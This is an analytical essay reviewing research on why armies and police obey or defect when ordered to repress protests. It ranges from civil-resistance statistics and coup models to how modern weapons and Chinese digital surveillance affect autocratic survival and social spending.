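### Why they obey or refuse

In October 2000, Serbs from all over the country converged on Belgrade to demand that Slobodan Milošević give up power. Police outside the presidential palace ignored an order to fire. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth recounts in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) that some of them later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd. Milošević had lost by then, so they had good reason to sound friendly to the winners. Chenoweth also thinks they had realised that siding with the crowd was in their long-term interests.

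A ruler can recruit soldiers and police who have no relatives among the protesters. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy filled its police and army with Sunnis, many of them from Pakistan and other countries, while most of the protesters in 2011 were Shia. Campaigns that bring out 3.5 per cent of a population at their peak have almost always won, but Bahrain's failed despite exceeding that share.

Personal dependence on the ruler has a similar effect. According to *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, forces with close ties to a dictator are more likely to repress a protest, and large nonviolent uprisings against such dictators are rarer. Money also helps keep forces loyal, but a ruler may offer it too late. On 4 December 2024, as rebels advanced through Syria, Bashar al-Assad ordered a 50 per cent raise for career soldiers, many of whom earned a few tens of dollars a month.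 Soldiers kept abandoning their posts, and he fled four days later.

Soldiers also have to consider whether the ruler will survive. Suppose a captain who refuses to fire will get ten years in prison if the ruler survives, and one who fires will get five years if the ruler falls. If the captain thinks the ruler will fall with probability *p*, his expected sentence is 10(1 − *p*) years for refusing and 5*p* years for firing, so he should refuse only if *p* is above two thirds. Each refusal makes the ruler's fall more likely, which gives other captains more reason to refuse. The same army may therefore obey completely or fall apart in an afternoon, much as the same crowd may stay quiet or revolt in Kuran's threshold model.

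If the next government seemed likely to impose a twenty-year sentence for shooting, the captain should refuse once *p* passed one third. But a captain who has already fired on a crowd faces that sentence whatever he does today, which gives him a strong reason to keep the ruler in power. The threat of prosecution therefore works best before the killing starts.

In Ukraine in 2004, senior intelligence officers who opposed a crackdown warned that using force against peaceful rallies was illegal and could lead to prosecution, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn* (Amegashie, 2014). They also said that if interior ministry troops came to Kyiv, the army and the security services would defend the civilians.

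One officer's refusal may achieve nothing if other officers obey. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. A court martial sent him to prison for five years, and in June his own troops were among those who shot their way into the city.

How a ruler organises his forces affects whom they expect to win. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* describes a study by Dworschak (2020) on whether forces join an uprising because they expect it to succeed. Dworschak distinguished rulers who split their forces to guard against coups from those who split them so that each part could specialise, and found that specialisation made defection less likely.

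### Campaigns since 1900

Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a regime, end an occupation or secede. Campaigns that relied on nonviolent methods such as protests, strikes and boycotts succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for violent campaigns.

The researchers counted a defection only if security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, were 46 times as high for nonviolent campaigns that caused such defections as for those that did not. Leaving partial successes aside, a nonviolent campaign with an even chance of success would have about a 98 per cent chance once the security forces defected. Defections had no statistically significant effect on the success of violent campaigns.

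This estimate, which comes from only 94 nonviolent campaigns, probably overstates the effect of defections. It counts any defection up to the end of a campaign, and some soldiers will have left because the ruler was already losing. Stephan and Chenoweth warned that their design could not establish causes because it did not track the order of events.

Large-scale defections occurred in 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so almost half succeeded without them. Even an army willing to shoot cannot easily force people to work, so strikes can still put pressure on a government. In South Africa, strikes, boycotts and sanctions led many white business owners to support the movement against apartheid.

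Other researchers now dispute the advantage of nonviolence itself. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) re-examined the fuller analysis in Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*. They found misreported results, and estimates that changed with modest, reasonable changes to the statistical models. They concluded that the data do not support a strong, general advantage for nonviolent campaigns, though they found no evidence that nonviolence backfires.

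Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026. In August they replied with *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*, a paper Chenoweth lists in *Data Projects*. The dispute is mainly about whether nonviolence works better than violence, and has less bearing on whether defections matter. However, the book's estimate that defections increase the probability of success by 60 per cent, as reported in E-International Relations' *Why Civil Resistance Works*, predates the corrections.

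### Why fewer revolts succeed

Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019. Overall success rates for finished campaigns hardly changed, at 51 per cent for nonviolent and 26 per cent for violent ones, but recent campaigns did much worse. In the 1990s, up to 65 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded. From 2010, fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and only 8 per cent of violent ones did.

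These are still the newest published success rates for all such campaigns, because Chenoweth has not set a release date for data up to 2021. Since 2010, governments have defeated about 90 per cent of mass movements that demanded democracy, according to the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, the Harvard group that Chenoweth directs.

In 2020, Chenoweth attributed the falling success rate of nonviolent campaigns mainly to changes in the movements. At its peak, the average campaign drew 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3 per cent after 2010. Organisers used social media to gather crowds quickly, often without the networks needed to sustain a strike, and the police could watch them online. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns of the 2010s had a violent fringe, compared with about a third in earlier decades. Street fighting gives a government an excuse to shoot,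 and probably makes it easier for the police to obey the order.

At the time, Chenoweth gave less weight to the ideas that regimes had become more entrenched or that the United States had stopped defending human rights. The timing supports giving less weight to the American explanation. In *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, Chenoweth and Shay found that success rates had been falling since 2001, fifteen years before Donald Trump's election accelerated the American retreat.

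By 2025, Chenoweth put more emphasis on what governments do, and told an audience that these movements' opponents had become better at defeating them (Tech Policy Press, *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*). Armed revolts were failing more often too, which bad protest tactics cannot explain. Harvard Magazine reports that defections are declining, especially among security forces. Governments purge officers whose loyalty they doubt and train the rest not to sympathize with crowds. Some also bring in foreign troops, as Bahrain did in 2011 and Kazakhstan in 2022.

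Better record-keeping may account for part of the fall. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged that their list could miss nonviolent movements that governments crushed at the start. If a list of 100 campaigns with 51 successes had missed another 50 that failed early, the true success rate would be 34 per cent. Small failed protests are much easier to find now that so many people have cameras, and recording more of them would lower both the success rate and the average campaign size. This explanation works less well for armed revolts, which usually leave a record.

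### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler could try to prevent defection by building a large, well-paid army, but an army that can crush a revolt can also depose him. Svolik put this problem, known as the guardianship dilemma, into a formal model in 2013. When only the army can defeat the opposition, it can demand money and freedom from civilian control in return for doing so, and both make it better able to seize power.

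In Svolik's account, the army is most likely to intervene when the threat from the population is moderate. If the threat is small, the police can deal with it and the army has little leverage. If the threat is overwhelming, the ruler gives the generals what they want in advance. When the threat is moderate, he tries to get away with conceding less, and the two sides may misjudge how far they can push each other.

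R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev argued in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015) that the guardianship dilemma is weaker than it looks. Officers who overthrow a ruler inherit his enemies, and may have to fight them with an army that the coup has divided. Suppose power is worth 100 to the officers and a coup succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If they stay loyal, they receive their pay as long as the regime survives. The last column of this simplified example shows how much the ruler must pay them to prevent a coup.

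| Threat to the regime | Chance that it survives if the army is loyal | Chance that the officers survive it after a coup | Pay needed for loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.95 | 0.9 | 76 |
| Strong | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40 |
| Strong, but the crowd goes home once the ruler has gone | 0.6 | 0.9 | 120 |

The payment needed to keep officers loyal falls from 76 to 40 when the enemy is stronger, because officers who seized power would probably lose it again. McMahon and Slantchev concluded that the danger of a coup comes from uncertainty about the threat. A ruler who believes the enemy is strong will pay 40, but officers who know it is weak will want 76.

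This argument works well for a foreign invader or a rebel army that would fight any government, but less well for a crowd that mainly wants one man to leave. Officers can end that kind of revolt by removing him, as in Dorsch and Maarek's model, and in the bottom row loyalty would cost more than power is worth. *Grist to the Mill of Subversion* points out that soldiers are less likely to ally with demonstrators during an insurgency, because they suspect that insurgents are behind the protests.

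An army can also refuse to fight for a ruler without wanting his job. In Amegashie's model, the ruler needs one level of pay to prevent a coup and may need a higher one to make the army fight a revolt. In a one-period version, the army receives *w* if the ruler survives and *B* under a democracy. Fighting costs it *m* and lowers the chance that the revolt succeeds by *d*, so it fights only if

*d(w − B)* is at least *m*.

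Suppose that *B* is 15, *m* is 10 and *d* is 0.5. The army has no reason to launch a coup as long as its pay is at least 15, but it will not fight for less than 35. A ruler who pays 25 is therefore safe from the army until a large crowd appears, when it will refuse to fight for him. If the army expected only 5 from a democracy, it would fight for 25. Amegashie found that people may therefore be worse off if they stand to gain more from democracy at the army's expense.

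Rulers have found ways to weaken the dilemma. In *The Durability of Client Regimes*, Casey (2020) found that dictatorships sponsored by the Soviet Union were less likely to collapse, but found no such effect for American, French or British sponsorship. Casey attributes this to Moscow making its clients adopt effective methods of preventing coups.

How harshly a ruler represses protesters can also affect whether he faces a coup or a revolution. Christian Davenport and two colleagues studied 69 African and Latin American states between 1990 and 2006. According to Inkstick Media's summary, rulers who repressed less than a challenge seemed to warrant were more vulnerable to coups, while those who repressed far more were more likely to be removed by revolution.

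### Armies that stood aside and armies that fired

It is hard to say whether anyone in Leipzig would have refused an order to shoot on 9 October 1989. Some members of the factory militias had failed to report for duty. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting regional party leader, telephoned Berlin for instructions. He received no decision in time and told the forces to hold back as the crowd approached.

Slantchev and Matush (2019) argue in *The Authoritarian Wager* that the communist governments of 1989 fell because they chose not to use their forces. East German police had dispersed demonstrators when ordered to, and Soviet troops later fired on a crowd in Lithuania. In their theory, a ruler who cannot repress enough to deter his opponents may let them protest, hoping the danger will rouse complacent supporters to defend him.

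But a government may withhold an order because it expects disobedience. In Amegashie's model, the army never refuses an order, because the ruler never gives one he knows it will refuse. Counting only open refusals therefore understates how much soldiers' attitudes matter. In Leipzig, the absence of some militiamen suggests that Hackenberg had some reason to doubt that his forces would obey.

Egypt and Syria faced similar uprisings in early 2011. Egypt's police fought the protesters and lost control of the streets, and on 31 January the army announced that it would not use force against the people. President Hosni Mubarak fell eleven days later. The generals could expect to keep their businesses and American aid without him, and many disliked what they saw as his plan to hand power to his son.

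Syria's officers had a lot to lose if Assad fell. Most were Alawites, members of a minority that makes up roughly a tenth of the population, and Assad's brother commanded one of the most important divisions. Tens of thousands of soldiers, mainly Sunnis, deserted in the years after the 2011 uprising began, and some formed armed groups. Assad lost much of his army, but the units around Damascus kept fighting, so he stayed in power until 2024. How many soldiers defect may therefore matter less than which units they belong to.

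In Bangladesh in 2024, security forces killed many people before the army stopped taking part. The UN human rights office estimated that up to 1,400 people may have died between 1 July and 15 August, most of them shot by security forces. The army chief, Waker-uz-Zaman, was related by marriage to Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina, but Reuters reported that he and his generals decided on the night of 4 August that soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Hasina fled the next day.

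Money may have influenced that decision. Bangladesh is one of the largest contributors to UN peacekeeping, which pays soldiers far more than they earn at home. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the BBC in 2025 that his office had warned the army it could lose this work if it joined the crackdown. The army said it knew of no such warning.

In Nepal, where voters can remove the government, police killed 19 people on 8 September 2025 during protests against corruption and a ban on social media. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day as crowds burned the parliament building. The army then took control of the streets but did not try to restore him.

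Madagascar's protests began in September 2025 over water and power cuts, and the UN human rights office reported at least 22 deaths in the first days. On 11 October, an army unit called CAPSAT, which had helped bring President Andry Rajoelina to power in 2009, urged other soldiers to refuse orders to shoot and joined the crowd in the capital. Other forces soon followed, and Rajoelina left the country.

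Iran's security forces kept firing on protesters during the unrest that began in late December 2025, and no sizeable unit is known to have changed sides. The unrest started when shopkeepers in Tehran protested over the collapse of the currency, and it spread across the country. The authorities cut off the internet on 8 January 2026, and security forces killed thousands of people, most of them within two days. The government acknowledged 3,117 deaths, while HRANA, a human rights group based in the United States, had counted about 7,000 by February.

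Iran relies on the Revolutionary Guards and their volunteer militia, the Basij, rather than its regular army to control crowds. Both forces recruit partly for ideological loyalty, and the Guards control large businesses that a new government might seize. Many members of both forces had also helped crush earlier protests, so they had more reason than Bangladesh's soldiers to fear what would follow a defeat.

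Killing protesters was not enough to save these governments. Peace Science Digest reports that 92 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 faced some lethal violence, compared with 80 per cent between 1900 and 2006. Police in Bangladesh and Nepal fired on crowds, and both governments fell. Iran's government survived because its forces kept obeying orders after the first deaths.

### When the army takes over

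When an army abandons a ruler, power may pass to civilians or to a soldier. In Bangladesh, student leaders rejected a military-backed government, and the economist Muhammad Yunus led a civilian government until elections. Nepal's army held talks with protesters, and a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, became interim prime minister within days. In Madagascar, CAPSAT's Colonel Michael Randrianirina announced on 14 October that the military was taking power, and he became president three days later.

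Egypt's generals ruled for more than a year after Mubarak and then allowed an election, which Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood won. In July 2013, after huge protests against Morsi, they removed him. The following month, the security forces cleared his supporters from Rabaa Square in Cairo and killed at least 817 people, by Human Rights Watch's count. The army could satisfy the protesters of 2011 by giving up Mubarak, but Morsi's supporters wanted it to give up its own power.

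Sudan's army removed Omar al-Bashir in April 2019 after months of protest. That June, security forces led by the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces killed more than a hundred people at a sit-in demanding civilian rule. They were attacking some of the same protesters whose revolt had given the generals the opportunity to remove Bashir. Bashir had built up the Rapid Support Forces partly to protect himself from his own army, but the two forces seized full control together in 2021. They went to war with each other in April 2023.

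## How modern weapons changed the odds of revolt (1820–2010)

Even if every soldier obeys, a ruler needs enough of them to stop a crowd, and the number depends on their weapons. Fifty men with machine guns can hold a square against a crowd that would soon overrun fifty men with muskets. Weapons have improved greatly since the early nineteenth century, and autocrats almost everywhere have bought the better ones.

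### Cheap weapons and large armies

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the novelist George Orwell argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make. When it is cheap and simple, he wrote, ordinary people have a chance, though he expected some exceptions to this rule. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. Almost any country could make a flintlock musket, and he thought the American and French revolutions had depended on it. Rifles were more complex but still cheap and easy to smuggle, so even Boers and Moroccans could fight for independence. He argued that every weapon invented since had favoured the state over the individual.

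The sociologist Stanislav Andreski focused more on how many people a war needs. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), he called the share of people who serve in the military the military participation ratio. He argued that societies with a high ratio tend to be more equal, because rulers cannot risk alienating the people who fight for them. On this view, cheap rifles made mass conscription possible and so encouraged wider political rights, until tanks and aircraft made mass armies less necessary. Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005) quotes his warning that the growing advantage of organised forces over "the unarmed population" would make it fairly easy to hold down the whole world.

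Orwell's argument is about whether people can match the ruler's weapons. Andreski's argument, about whether the ruler can manage without the people, applies better to the unarmed crowds in Leipzig or Dhaka, who did not need guns. They benefited if the government needed thousands of men to stop them and could not count on all those men to obey.

### Measuring two centuries of weapons

In *Jumping the Gun* (2023), the political scientist Jacob Hariri and the economist Asger Wingender, both at the University of Copenhagen, tested whether better weapons had helped autocrats. They dated the adoption of 29 types of weapon across 169 countries between 1820 and 2010. The weapons fall into six categories: small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, attack aircraft and combat helicopters.

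The dataset records only whether a government had each type of weapon, because sources from before the twentieth century rarely mention how many. Leaving out quantities loses less information than it might seem to, because armies like standard equipment and replace old weapons quickly. Russia, for example, adopted a new rifle in 1891 and made two million within five years. A country's level of arms technology is the number of weapon types it has adopted, including any it has since replaced with better ones.

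This count treats a new rifle as equal to a new jet fighter, but it does reflect fighting power. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) compared it with the outcomes of 103 wars between states. Countries that attacked a less advanced enemy won 89 per cent of the time, and those that attacked a more advanced one won 50 per cent.

Orwell's rule leaves out how much damage a weapon does for its price. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*, a skilled soldier with a flintlock could fire two or three times a minute and hit a target at most 75 metres away. According to Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development*, a modern assault rifle costs the American government only two and a half times as much as a flintlock did. A tank costs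 far more than a musket, but it also does far more damage per dollar and per soldier. It can therefore be much too expensive for rebels and still make repression cheaper for a ruler.

Some advanced weapons have since spread beyond states. Burilkov notes in *The democratisation of asymmetry* that only powerful armies used to have precision-guided missiles, but militias such as Yemen's Houthis now have them too. But Iran backs the Houthis, and few popular movements have a state to arm them. Missiles also do little to help protesters fill a square and persuade the police to go home.

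### Poor countries with modern armies

In Western Europe, weapons and the rest of the economy developed together. Krupp and Vickers made steel before they made guns, and Henry Bessemer invented his process for mass-producing steel because he wanted stronger artillery. The industrial growth that gave governments better ways to repress people also created a middle class that demanded political rights.

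Outside Western Europe, countries usually acquired modern weapons before their economies developed. In 2010, the world's poorest countries had a lower average income than the richest had in 1820, but they had adopted as many types of weapon as the rich countries had adopted by the 1960s. Hariri and Wingender call this a coercive imbalance. The Journal of Politics blog's *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness* reports that most countries in every region except Western Europe are further behind in economic development than in weapons.

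One reason is that a single ministry can decide to buy a weapon, while thousands of firms must each decide to buy a new machine. Within Britain, the navy also adopted copper plating for ships' hulls faster than merchant shipowners did. It first ordered the plating for large warships in 1779 and had fitted it to the entire fleet by 1786, when only 3 per cent of the merchant ships registered with Lloyd's of London had it. Thirty years later, only 18 per cent did.

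### Do better-armed autocracies democratise less?

Hariri and Wingender report in *The Perils of Modern Arms* that, at the same income per person, the better-armed half of autocracies are only half as likely to become democracies as the other half. This could mean that weapons keep autocrats in power, or merely that autocrats who are already secure have more money and time to buy them.

To separate these possibilities, Hariri and Wingender used an instrument, which is something that affects a country's weapons but should not affect its politics in any other way. Their instrument was the weapons that other countries had adopted. They gave nearer countries more weight, so a country 500 kilometres away counts four times as much as one 2,000 kilometres away. A ruler does not decide what weapons his neighbours buy, but he tends to buy similar ones. If autocracies in well-armed regions democratise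 less, the ruler's own strength is therefore a less likely explanation.

They estimated that an autocracy with the most advanced weapons is about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become a democracy in any given year than one with the least advanced. If the annual chance were 2.3 per cent for the worst-armed autocracies and 1 per cent for the best-armed, about 21 per cent of the worst-armed and 10 per cent of the best-armed would become democracies within ten years. Within fifty years, about 69 and 40 per cent would.

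The estimate is valid only if neighbours' weapons affect a country's politics solely through the weapons its own ruler adopts, which is open to doubt. In the 2025 data, countries adopted a weapon about three years sooner if a neighbour had been quick to adopt it. Hariri and Wingender think this is because a better-armed neighbour is a threat. But a ruler facing such a threat can also call protesters traitors, and a friendly, well-armed neighbour can send troops to help a ruler, as Saudi Arabia did in Bahrain. In both cases, the neighbour's weapons would make democracy less likely even if the ruler's own made no difference.

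Hariri and Wingender checked for signs of such a problem by testing whether the instrument was related to income, trade, wars or smaller military disputes, and concluded that it was not. Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, repeated these checks and much of the rest of the analysis with the original data.

The main estimates stayed about the same size when Sen and her co-authors gave older weapons less weight, although some became less statistically certain. Under this weighting, a weapon adopted in 1900 counted a hundredth as much in 2000 as one adopted in 1999. Leaving out any one country, decade or region also made little difference, so the result does not depend on, for example, the Middle East or the wave of democratisation after 1989.

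The checks on the instrument were less clear. Sen and colleagues shuffled its values among the countries 1,000 times and counted how often a shuffled version was related to each of the four factors at least as strongly as the real one. This happened once for income, 21 times for wars and never for trade or disputes. The real relationships are therefore stronger than chance would usually produce, so the instrument may reflect something besides weapons.

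This test has its own weaknesses. Rebuilding the instrument for each shuffle would have taken about ten days of computing, so Sen and her co-authors shuffled the finished values instead. Neighbouring countries naturally have similar values, and shuffling scatters them across the map, so an ordinary regional pattern can look like more than chance. In addition, Hariri and Wingender's main estimates already allow for income. There is good evidence that better-armed autocracies democratise less often, but weaker evidence that the weapons are the reason.

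### Where resistance leads to democracy

If weapons work by defeating revolts, a revolt should achieve less against a well-armed ruler. Hariri and Wingender tested this with Chenoweth's list of resistance campaigns. In the less well-armed half of autocracies, the chance of democratisation was 15 percentage points higher a year after a campaign began, and it was still raised after five years. In the better-armed half, the effect was small and statistically insignificant after one year, and close to zero after that. (They allowed for income in dividing the countries, so the better-armed half consists of those whose weapons are advanced for their level of development.)

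This is the most direct evidence that weapons weaken the threat of revolt, and it may understate their effect. Resistance contributed to about two in three democratisations between 1820 and 2010. But many campaigns never begin where people expect to be shot, and no list of campaigns includes them. Those that do begin against a well-armed ruler may have the best prospects, and even they rarely led to democracy.

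A campaign can also overthrow a ruler without bringing democracy. The Shah of Iran had some of the most advanced aircraft in the world in 1979 and still lost power to a revolution, but another autocracy replaced his, so by this measure the revolution failed. Hariri and Wingender report, however, that advanced weapons also make every other kind of regime change less likely, except military coups.

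Since 1816, less well-armed autocracies have democratised about twice as often as better-armed ones, but most of the difference arose before the Second World War and after 1989. Hariri and Wingender suggest that the relationship may have been different during the Cold War. American or Soviet support may have mattered more to a ruler then than the weapons he already had. The communist governments of Eastern Europe had plenty of tanks and jets in 1989, but they fell within months once it was clear that Soviet troops would not rescue them.

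### Armies, taxes and officials

Weapons can also affect how much a ruler needs his population when there is no revolt. In a second paper, which covers 1850 to 2010, Hariri and Wingender start from a common explanation of how European states developed. Muskets took little training to use and worked best in volleys, so rulers needed large armies. To pay for these armies, rulers needed taxes and officials to collect them, and they granted their subjects legal rights and representation in return. A ruler who can buy tanks and aircraft has less reason to make this bargain.

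The data support part of this account. Among countries with the same military budget, those with more advanced weapons have fewer soldiers. Countries whose weapons are advanced for their level of development are less democratic and use violent repression more often. They invest less in censuses and other ways of gathering statistics, and their officials are more corrupt and less competent.

The corruption finding is relevant to theft, which the studies of voting and welfare did not measure. It fits the idea that rulers take more from the population when they have less to fear from it. But it would also fit a ruler who lets tax collection decay because he no longer needs the money for a large army. Bribes to a customs officer are also different from money that goes to the ruler, unless he allows them in order to keep his supporters happy.

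Better weapons can suddenly change how much an elite spends on the poor. In the earlier example of Acemoglu and Robinson's rich elite, weapons that cut the cost of repression from 18 to 15 per cent of income would end transfers to the poor altogether.

Conscripts can bargain for rights, but a government can also use them to put down a strike. Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo found in 2012 that countries with more soldiers per inhabitant were less likely to become democracies.

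### Weapons that still need crews

Every weapon in the 2023 study needs people to operate it, and Hariri and Wingender did not record whether those people were willing to fire on a crowd. Egypt sent modern tanks into Cairo in 2011, but their crews did not shoot. In Libya that February, two air force pilots flew their jets to Malta and said they had refused to bomb protesters in Benghazi.

Better weapons let a ruler rely on fewer people, which makes it easier to choose loyal ones. Suppose only a fifth of an army of 10,000 would fire on a crowd. Those 2,000 soldiers are too few if clearing the capital takes 5,000 riflemen, but more than enough if it takes 500 people to crew tanks and helicopters. Assad used combat helicopters against protesters while many of his ordinary soldiers were deserting.

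If past weapons helped autocrats by reducing the number of people who had to obey, drones and robots might help them more. The history of tanks and rifles is a poor guide to how much more, because rulers always needed people to operate those weapons. Armed drones, which still have human operators, are one of the 29 types in the 2025 version of the data. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) extends the list to 31 types, including ballistic missiles.

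The people who operate advanced weapons can also turn them on the ruler, which may be why such weapons have not made coups less likely. Hariri and Wingender suggest that new equipment makes an army better able to seize power but also more contented. The political scientist Samuel Huntington advised new democracies to give their officers "new and fancy tanks, planes, armored cars", because it would make them happy. *Arms Transfers and Coups d'État*, a study of 35 African countries, found that arms deliveries reduced coups there in the long run but also strengthened the army relative to civilian institutions, which contributed indirectly to instability.

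## Digital surveillance in place of social spending (China since 1998)

Surveillance can help a ruler earlier than tanks and helicopters can, because police who know who is likely to organise a protest can arrest them before a crowd gathers. It may also make welfare less useful to him. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu argued that a ruler who can identify his most determined opponents will arrest them and spend less on everyone else, and tested this in China.

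### Why moderates lose

Xu distinguishes radicals, who strongly dislike the regime and are likely to organise protests, from moderates, who might join them. Both hide their opinions, so the ruler cannot tell them apart. He can try to keep everyone quiet with welfare and public services. These will not satisfy the radicals, but contented moderates stay at home, leaving the radicals too few to endanger him.

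If surveillance exposes the radicals, the autocrat can arrest them. The moderates then have nobody to organise them, so he has less reason to keep them contented, and they lose benefits even though they are not arrested themselves.

Suppose that a town has 990 moderates and 10 radicals. Welfare that keeps the moderates at home costs 1 per person, or 1,000 a year. Policing and prison for the radicals would cost only 200, but if the police fail to find them, the ruler faces an uprising that costs him 4,000. If the police find them with probability *d*, relying on arrests costs him on average

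*200 + 4,000(1 − d)*.

When *d* is 0.5, this comes to 2,200, so he pays for welfare. Once *d* rises above 0.8, arrests are cheaper. At 0.9, arrests cost him 600, so he saves 400 a year, and the moderates lose a total of 990.

An autocrat could also bribe the radicals, but Xu thinks prison is usually cheaper. A radical can take the money and keep organising, and other people may protest because they resent the special treatment. Mass arrests would require less information, but they harm the economy and can turn more people against the regime. The theory therefore applies best to stable autocracies that have limited budgets and cannot rely on oil or mineral revenue.

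More arrests may also teach people to hide their opinions better, which is the dictator's dilemma again. Xu suggests that a ruler can limit this by keeping most arrests quiet and publicising a few as a warning.

### Testing the theory with the Golden Shield

In 1998, China's Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield, a national police surveillance system. The first phase, finished in 2005, connected population databases to identity card scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports. It also included software that searched websites for sensitive keywords. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras from 2006 under the 3111 Initiative.

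China has about 3,000 counties and city districts, with an average of half a million residents each. Their governments pay for local police, welfare and schools, and decide how to divide much of the money. Their leaders' promotions depend partly on preventing unrest. These leaders therefore face a choice like the one in the theory, although a county leader who fails to prevent a protest risks his career rather than his life.

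Xu compared changes in counties that had a surveillance system with changes in counties that did not yet have one. This removes the effect of lasting differences, such as one county being richer than another, but it assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. In 2006 the ministry honoured the police in about 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, for completing the first phase. To study that phase, Xu compared these prefectures with the other 280 or so.

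The cameras are a better test because they arrived in three waves, in 2008, 2010 and 2012. They reached about 660 pilot counties spread fairly evenly across the country, and past political arrests did not predict which counties the authorities chose. The arrest data cover about 2,860 counties.

| What was measured | Surveillance phase | Difference from counties without the system |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | Databases and internet monitoring | 3.6 to 11.6 per cent higher |
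| Welfare spending | Databases and internet monitoring | About 31 million yuan lower per county |
| Agriculture spending | Databases and internet monitoring | About 10 million yuan lower per county |
| Education spending | Databases and internet monitoring | No clear difference |
| Political arrests | Cameras | 0.08 to 0.10 more per county per year |
| Hospital beds | Cameras | 2.4 per cent fewer |
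| Grain harvest | Cameras | 4.7 per cent smaller |
| Oil crop harvest | Cameras | About 11 per cent smaller |
| Welfare centres and their beds, school pupils | Cameras | No clear difference |

Where the table gives a range, the two figures come from statistical methods with different assumptions. If either set of assumptions is right, the true effect should lie within that range.

The cameras added about a tenth of a political arrest per county each year, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. Across the 660 pilot counties, that is roughly 60 more arrests a year, which fits the idea that a government can target a few organisers and leave everyone else alone. The true number is certainly higher, because the count includes only arrests that human rights organisations heard about.

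By 2017, pilot counties were arresting no more people than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may already have imprisoned most dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but the data cannot show which explanation is correct. Other counties had probably also installed cameras by then, which would close the gap even if cameras still worked.

The lower welfare spending is the most important evidence for the claim that surveillance replaces co-optation. Counties might instead have moved money from welfare to the police, but Xu answers that the combined reductions in welfare, agriculture and education were about 60 per cent larger than the increase in security spending. The estimate for education is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the reductions are still about 40 per cent larger without it.

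County leaders may have spent the difference on large construction projects, which help them win promotion. Xu tested whether surveillance reduces social spending, but did not measure whether leaders stole any of the money saved.

The spending data end in 2007, two years after the first phase finished and well before facial recognition was in wide use. Police forces that won an award for efficiency may have had ambitious leaders who would have spent more on security anyway, though this is less likely because spending in the two groups followed similar trends before 2006. The welfare comparison is in yuan instead of percentages, so large and rich counties influence it most.

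The evidence from the camera phase is patchier. Schools and welfare centres showed no change, and harvests are an indirect measure of government support for farmers. If pilot counties were turning farmland into suburbs faster than others, their harvests would have shrunk without any cut in support. The figures on hospitals and harvests also leave out city districts, where street cameras are likely to matter most.

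Welfare in China grew while surveillance expanded. The central government introduced a rural pension scheme in 2009, and by 2011 public health insurance covered about 95 per cent of the population. Xu found that welfare grew more slowly in counties with surveillance than in counties without it, which suggests that it would have grown faster with less surveillance.

A ruler can also use information about individuals without cameras or many arrests. Xu gives the example of Venezuela, where Hugo Chávez's government obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office in 2004. Officials throughout the bureaucracy received the list in a simple computer program called Maisanta. Afterwards, the earnings of people on the list fell by 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

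### Facial recognition and later unrest

Facial recognition lets police find people faster than identity cards and keyword searches do. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether Chinese police buy it in response to unrest and whether it works. They matched 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. About a quarter of the reports were of protests, and the rest were of public demands or threats, such as threats to start a boycott. In one 2018 contract, police in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

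An increase of about 18 incidents of unrest in a prefecture (one standard deviation) led police to sign roughly 0.7 more contracts for facial recognition in the next quarter (about 0.2 of a standard deviation). The average was 1.7 contracts per quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

It is harder to tell whether the software then reduces unrest. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so the places with the most software could also have the most protests even if the software works well. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. When unrest occurs elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain that day affect whether it also breaks out locally. Police cannot control the weather, so the researchers could compare unrest under similar conditions in prefectures with more or less software.

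They found that one standard deviation more police software reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. The effect fell by more than half where the police had bought both software and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference, which suggests that identifying people matters more than filming them.

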